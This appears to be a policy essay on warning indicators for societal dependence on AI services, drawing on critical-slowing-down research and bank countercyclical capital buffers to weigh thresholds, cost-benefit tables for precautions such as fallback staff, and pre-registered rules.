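The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds that the best AI systems are about as accurate as superforecasters on a standard set of questions. These systems can answer thousands of questions, so cost need not limit how many an authority asks. An authority that used them would also need human forecasters, because an AI outage could otherwise disable its warning system along with everything else that depends on AI.

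### Slower recovery as a warning

Ecologists have proposed a warning sign that doesn't require a list of past crises. As a system nears a tipping point, the forces that pull it back to normal weaken, so it recovers more slowly from small shocks. Scientists call this critical slowing down. For example, a lake might at first clear within days after each storm. As fertilizer from nearby farms builds up, clearing takes longer, until one storm leaves the lake permanently green.

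A simple formula describes the recovery. If y is the distance from normal in a given week, then

next week's y = φ × this week's y + new shock

With φ = 0.5, half of a disturbance remains after one week. With φ = 0.9, it takes between six and seven weeks to halve. Analysts can estimate φ from ordinary fluctuations through the autocorrelation, which measures how closely each value resembles the one before. Slow recovery also lets shocks pile up, which raises the variance:

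variance of y = variance of the shocks ÷ (1 − φ²)

Going from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the variance about four times as large. A rise in both statistics is the usual warning sign.

According to Du Plessis and colleagues, the method works only if the system approaches its tipping point slowly and steadily, the shocks are small and simple, and the data are frequent and accurate. Otherwise, it can miss a collapse or warn of one that never comes. Data processing can also mislead, since smoothing a series changes its variance and autocorrelation.

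Relying on simulations alone can make an indicator look much more useful than it is, as a study of honey bees shows. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) analyzed models of a colony and found that slowing down should precede collapse. The signal was clear in simulations with 10,000 days of data, but detecting it took longer and denser records than beekeepers usually have. In temperature records from real hives, the warning trends appeared but barely distinguished the colonies that collapsed from those that survived. A fall in average temperature distinguished them slightly better, though still not well.

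Studies of people have the same difficulty with false alarms. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) found slowing down in 88.2 percent of students before they dropped out of a course, but this figure does not give the false-alarm rate. The study also notes that a sudden event, such as moving to another town, can make a student leave without warning. In finance, *Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions in real-world non-autonomous systems* (2024) cites a 2016 paper by Quentin Hoarau and co-authors that found no slowing down before financial meltdowns but suggested that rising variability could signal systemic risk.

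Could an authority read recovery times after AI outages in this way? It would have to measure how long users take to return to normal, because the time a provider needs to restart its service mostly reflects the skill of its engineers. Consider an office that receives 100 claims an hour. It can process 110 an hour with AI and 60 without. During a three-hour outage it falls behind by 120 claims, and afterward it catches up by ten an hour, which takes 12 hours. In general,

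recovery time = length of outage × (claims received − capacity without AI) ÷ (capacity with AI − claims received)

| | Claims received per hour | Capacity without AI | Recovery time after three hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60 | 12 hours |
| Staff have lost skill | 100 | 20 | 24 hours |
| Office is busier | 105 | 60 | 27 hours |

Recovery slows in both of the lower rows, but only the loss of skill means staff have become less able to work without AI. The busier office has less spare capacity to catch up, which could happen with any technology. To tell the two apart, an authority would need to record the number of claims and the output during the outage. With those figures, it could measure the lost skill directly and would no longer need the theory of tipping points.

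It is also doubtful that the theory's conditions hold here. Outages vary in timing and length, and model updates, which providers release every few months, can change an office's performance overnight. A government order that cuts off a foreign provider is a sudden shock, without the slow approach the theory assumes. Gradual disempowerment might fit that assumption better, but nobody has a time series of human influence from which to calculate φ.

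### Which evidence counts for what

Simulations are most useful for ruling out bad indicators before anything goes wrong. They are less reliable for ranking good ones and poor at setting a threshold. In the ten-firm model, raising provider B's spare capacity from five firms to seven lowers the loss from 18 to 6 percent with trained staff and from 30 to 18 percent without them. The case without trained staff is still worse, but neither case is now a crisis. A threshold based on the first version would give a false alarm in the second, and only data on providers' actual spare capacity could show which version is more realistic.

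Short-term predictions are better for ranking the remaining indicators because they can be scored against real events. The ranking holds for small failures but may change for large ones. Recovery times are the weakest test because a slower recovery has too many possible causes. They are still worth collecting as a measure of how well offices cope.

Experts can supply one missing number needed to set a warning threshold, the chance of a crisis before any signal appears. But if their estimates range from 0.5 to 3 percent a year, the odds against a crisis vary by a factor of about six, and so does the number of false alarms worth accepting to catch one more crisis.

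## How should authorities act on a warning whose error rates are unknown?

Bank regulators have long acted on an indicator they know is unreliable. Their main tool is the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks must build up in good times and can use in bad ones.

### What regulators do with the credit-to-GDP gap

The buffer is a percentage of a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. For a bank with $200 billion of such assets, a buffer of 2.5 percent means another $5 billion of shareholders' money. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) ties the buffer to the credit-to-GDP gap. The suggested buffer is zero up to a gap of 2 points and 2.5 percent from a gap of 10 points. In between,

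suggested buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

A gap of 6 therefore gives 1.25 percent. Banks get up to 12 months to meet an increase, but a cut takes effect immediately so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending.

A sliding scale reduces the errors of a single threshold but does not remove them. Based on the gaps that Beltran and colleagues recorded before 2007–2008, it would have given Belgium and France, both missed by a threshold of 9, buffers of up to 1.8 and 1.1 percent. Germany, Austria and Switzerland would have had none, and five countries that escaped the crisis would have had the full 2.5 percent.

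The Basel Committee therefore tells authorities not to apply the scale mechanically and to check, for example, whether the gap has risen only because output fell. Suppose credit stays at $1.5 trillion while yearly output drops from $1 trillion to $950 billion. The ratio of credit to output rises by almost 8 points. If the gap was zero before, the scale now suggests a buffer of about 1.8 percent in the middle of a recession. The Committee's current guidelines, *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), still warn that the gap "does not always work well".

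The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) calls this approach guided discretion, meaning that authorities combine a rules-based approach with their own discretion (ESRB, 2014). They must publish a suggested buffer every quarter as a benchmark, according to the text reprinted by Lexaris, but they may set a different one. They use the indicator to start a discussion, and they have to explain their decision.

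In practice, authorities seem to have replaced the guide with their own judgment. Döme and Sigmund (2025), in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, found that European authorities follow neither the Basel scale nor the other variables that the ESRB recommends. They also calculate that the scale, applied before 2007–2008, would have given European banks enough capital to cover the €240 billion of government support they received. This is weaker evidence for the scale than it seems, because the Basel Committee designed it in 2010 using data that included that crisis. The Bank of England used a stricter test. It estimated that British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5 to 5 percent, above the scale's maximum, to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending (Basel Committee, *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer*, 2024).

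### A buffer that needs no signal

Many authorities now require a positive neutral buffer, which banks hold even when risks seem neither low nor high. In November 2024, the Basel Committee listed 17 jurisdictions that had one or were introducing one, at rates between 0.5 and 2 percent. On March 31, 2026, the ESRB counted 17 in the European Economic Area alone, including Denmark and Norway, which build up the buffer early without an explicit neutral rate. The Basel list includes four jurisdictions outside that area (Australia, Britain, Hong Kong and South Africa), so the total is at least 21 if South Africa went ahead with what was then a proposal.

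Authorities give three main reasons for building up bank capital early. They may recognize a danger too late, they want more capital that they can release in a crisis, and a gradual build-up costs banks less. *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, from Denmark's Systemic Risk Council, adds that the data arrive with a delay. The capital also helps when a crisis has nothing to do with credit. Britain released its buffer after the 2016 vote to leave the European Union and again when Covid-19 arrived, and no credit indicator could have predicted either. Yicai's *英国央行：将逆周期缓冲资本率维持在2%不变* (2026) reports that the Bank of England kept the buffer rate at 2 percent in November 2026 so that banks would have room for unexpected shocks.

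Authorities mostly set the rate by estimating how much banks could lose, using stress tests or past crises, and adding their own judgment. They don't need a good estimate of when the next crisis will come. The Dutch central bank, for instance, started from the €12 billion that Dutch banks lost at the worst point between 2007 and 2016.

The number of adopters doesn't prove that the policy works, because most built up their neutral buffers only after the pandemic and have had little chance to release them. Some countries without a neutral buffer object that it overlaps with other capital requirements or that the law is unclear. The ESRB (2025) and the European Central Bank suggest clarifying the law, partly by giving the credit-to-GDP gap a less prominent role.

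### Which measures are worth taking at any plausible probability?

As with extra bank capital, a precaution against an AI crisis is worth taking if its cost is less than the chance of a crisis times the loss the precaution would avoid. The chance is the hardest part to estimate. If it is between 1 and 6 percent for the coming year before any signal, and the indicator is between worthless and as good as the credit-to-GDP gap, the odds formula used for banking crises gives a chance of 1 to 20 percent after a signal.

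An authority can rule some measures in or out without knowing a warning's error rates. All the figures in the table are hypothetical, including the $10 billion cost of a week without a country's main AI services. The last three columns show each measure's expected gain in millions of dollars, after subtracting its cost.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Loss avoided in a crisis | Break-even chance | Gain at 1% | Gain at 5% | Gain at 20% |
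|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the most dependent organizations | $2 million | $0.5 billion | 0.4% | 3 | 23 | 98 |
| Rehearse working without AI | $20 million | $3 billion | 0.7% | 10 | 130 | 580 |
| Keep trained staff in all essential services | $150 million | $5 billion | 3% | −100 | 100 | 850 |
| Reserve spare capacity at a second provider | $400 million | $4 billion | 10% | −360 | −200 | 400 |
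| Halve the use of AI in essential services | $3 billion | $6 billion | 50% | −2,940 | −2,700 | −1,800 |

Inspections and rehearsals are worth their cost across the whole range of probabilities, and halving AI use never is, so the disagreement about probability matters only for the two measures in between. Adopting one measure can also reduce the benefit of another. If rehearsals have already cut the possible loss from $10 billion to $7 billion, trained staff who halve the remaining loss save $3.5 billion instead of $5 billion, and their break-even probability rises from 3 to 4.3 percent.

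An authority could average the possible probabilities, as some economists would say it should, but its decision could then depend on weights that nobody has evidence to choose between. If 1 and 20 percent seem equally likely, the average is 10.5 percent and the spare capacity is just worth buying, but with weights of 60 and 40 percent the average is 8.6 percent and it isn't. It therefore makes sense to start with the measures that don't depend on these weights.

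Acting on a warning can also be easier to reverse than waiting. An authority can cancel a rehearsal program within a year if it proves unnecessary, but a hospital that has let its experienced typists go may need years to train others. Keeping trained staff for one more year costs $150 million at most. If the chance of a crisis is actually 20 percent, each year without them costs $850 million on average, and that loss continues after the authority changes its mind, until new staff are trained.

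The rule is much less useful for gradual disempowerment, because nobody knows whether halving AI use in essential services would prevent people from losing influence. If it would not, the loss avoided is zero, however terrible the outcome. If the possible loss is $1 trillion instead of $10 billion and halving AI use still avoids 60 percent of it, the break-even chance falls from 50 to 0.5 percent, so a large enough loss would justify almost any restriction that is assumed to work. An authority would therefore need some reason to think that a measure works before applying the rule.

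### Three responses to AI dependence

The mildest response is to inspect a sector more closely when an indicator passes a threshold. If unbacked reliance in a sector passes 10 percent, for example, inspectors might have three months to visit its ten largest organizations, have a few of them work without AI for a day, and publish the results. A badly chosen threshold would then waste a few weeks of work. Inspectors should also visit some randomly chosen sectors below the threshold to find problems it misses.

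A closer look may lead to no action. European bank authorities have to calculate a suggested buffer every quarter, but Döme and Sigmund found no sign that they follow it. It would help to require the authority, by the end of the three months, to either order a measure or publish its reasons for not ordering one.

Authorities can use amber and red zones to keep their response in proportion to the warning. An authority might call unbacked reliance of 10 to 20 percent amber and anything higher red, then require rehearsals in the amber zone and backup staff in the red one. Organizations could see the stricter rules coming, and a rise from 9 to 11 percent would trigger only rehearsals. But the zones would imply more knowledge than authorities have. Aldasoro and colleagues based their zones for credit on the share of past crises that each threshold caught, while zones for AI dependence would rest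 on judgment alone.

How much harm this does depends on what a red signal triggers. Suppose a region performs 50,000 colonoscopies a year and a red signal makes it suspend AI in all of them. In the trials that Zhou cites, the share of examinations in which doctors found adenomas was 8 percentage points higher with AI. If the signal was a false alarm and no outage followed, doctors would therefore miss adenomas in about 4,000 patients that AI would have helped them find. Most adenomas never become cancerous, but some do, so the unnecessary suspension would harm some of these patients.

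If the region instead required doctors to do one examination in 20 without AI, the rule would affect about 200 patients. A doctor who performs 500 examinations a year would do 25 of them unaided. No study shows whether that is enough to preserve the skill, though the unaided results would reveal a decline. Authorities should therefore respond to a red warning with practice and preparation before they limit useful AI.

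A standing minimum of fallback capacity is the closest equivalent to the positive neutral buffer. An authority might require every emergency department to have enough trained staff on each shift to treat urgent patients without AI, whatever any indicator shows. This would protect people when the indicator is wrong and when a foreign government cuts off a provider overnight. As with the Dutch buffer, the authority could set the minimum by estimating losses, in this case using the results of rehearsals.

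The main objection to a minimum is its cost, which organizations pay even in years without a crisis. In the table, trained staff in all essential services are not worth their cost if the chance of a crisis is only 1 percent. A narrower requirement could be worth its cost. If staff in emergency care and payments cost $30 million a year and would avoid $3.5 billion of the loss, the break-even chance is 0.9 percent. A staffing minimum also covers less than a bank's minimum capital, which absorbs losses from any source. A spare typist can replace an AI scribe but not an AI system that reads X-rays. For common errors, the minimum would have to be a fixed number of independent checks each month.

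I would set a small standing minimum for the few services where an interruption could kill people or stop payments, and a threshold that triggers closer inspection for all other services. Zones help explain the results to the public, but they should not trigger automatic restrictions on AI until there is evidence of where the red zone should begin.

### When a warning prevents the crisis

An indicator can look less accurate because people acted on its warnings. If a warning leads a country to train backup staff and the next long outage does little damage, the warning counts as a false alarm because no crisis followed.

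The effect can be large. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 quarters come before a crisis, and the credit-to-GDP gap gives 80 correct signals and 185 false alarms if authorities do not respond. The table shows how the gap would score if they acted on every signal and prevented some of the crises.

| Crises prevented after a signal | Correct signals | Recorded false alarms | Share of pre-crisis quarters caught | Noise-to-signal ratio |
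|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 185 | 80% | 0.26 |
| Half | 40 | 225 | 67% | 0.36 |
| Three quarters | 20 | 245 | 50% | 0.51 |
| Nine tenths | 8 | 257 | 29% | 0.93 |

The indicator is equally good in every row, but in the last row it seems barely better than chance. Officials who trusted that score might abandon the indicator and allow the crises to return. An authority could just as easily make the opposite mistake and call every false alarm a crisis it had prevented, in which case no record could ever prove the indicator wrong.

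Outages can provide evidence that a crisis was averted. Suppose payments stay at 90 percent of normal during a two-day outage, and staff process a third of those payments by hand. Without those staff, payments would have fallen to 60 percent, well below the 75 percent line in the draft definition of an interruption. If the same happened in two more sectors, the authority could record an averted crisis using figures anyone can check.

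Authorities can also compare organizations that got help with others that had to wait. Suppose 40 hospitals exceed the warning threshold but trainers can reach only 20 of them in the first year. A lottery is a fair way to choose. If the waiting hospitals lose 12 percent of their appointments in an outage that year, the trained ones 4 percent and hospitals below the threshold 3 percent, the warning was right and the training worked. If the waiting hospitals also lose only 3 percent, the warning was probably false. This comparison tests the indicator only on small failures. It can't be used for a national measure such as the capital buffer, which has no waiting group, and authorities should not delay help to create one when there is enough for everyone.

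### Publishing the rules in advance

An authority that chooses its definitions after an outage can make almost any indicator look good. Medical researchers had a similar problem. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. They found a significant benefit in 17 of 30 trials from before 2000, but in only two of 25 after 2000, when researchers had to declare in advance what they would measure. Other changes may explain part of the fall.

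An authority for AI dependence could register the following with an outside body before it collects any data:

- the list of essential functions and the formula for the indicator
- the threshold, and what the authority will do when a sector passes it
- the target event, including the conditions for calling a crisis averted
- the probability of that event above and below the threshold, with a date for checking

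The authority can test these probabilities against what happens. Suppose it covers 120 pairs of a region and a sector, half of them above the threshold. It predicts that an AI outage will cut output by at least a tenth for six hours in 2027, with a 30 percent chance for each pair above the threshold and 10 percent for each pair below it. It should then see about 18 failures in the first group and six in the second. If it sees seven and six, the threshold is nearly useless for predicting these smaller failures. If it sees 18 and six, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, unless the failures all came from one outage. The authority also has to record where it intervened, because its own measures could reduce the failures in the first group from 18 to seven.

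Publishing the formula for the Basel scale was useful. The Basel Committee did so in 2010, which let Döme and Sigmund check 15 years later what authorities had done with it. But the committee did not register any probabilities of a crisis, so nobody can score the committee on probability forecasts.

Organizations may find ways to stay just below a published threshold without becoming safer. To make this harder, the authority can keep its test dates secret, or put the exact threshold in a sealed file and open it after a year. Secret test dates are probably better, because a sealed threshold can't put pressure on anyone until it is opened.

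The first thresholds will be guesses, and the authority must be free to correct them. Each change should apply only to later data, and for several years the authority should also keep calculating signals under the old threshold. If it raises the threshold from 10 to 15 percent in 2029, the signals from sectors that were at 12 percent in 2027 stay in the record, whether or not they turned out to be right.
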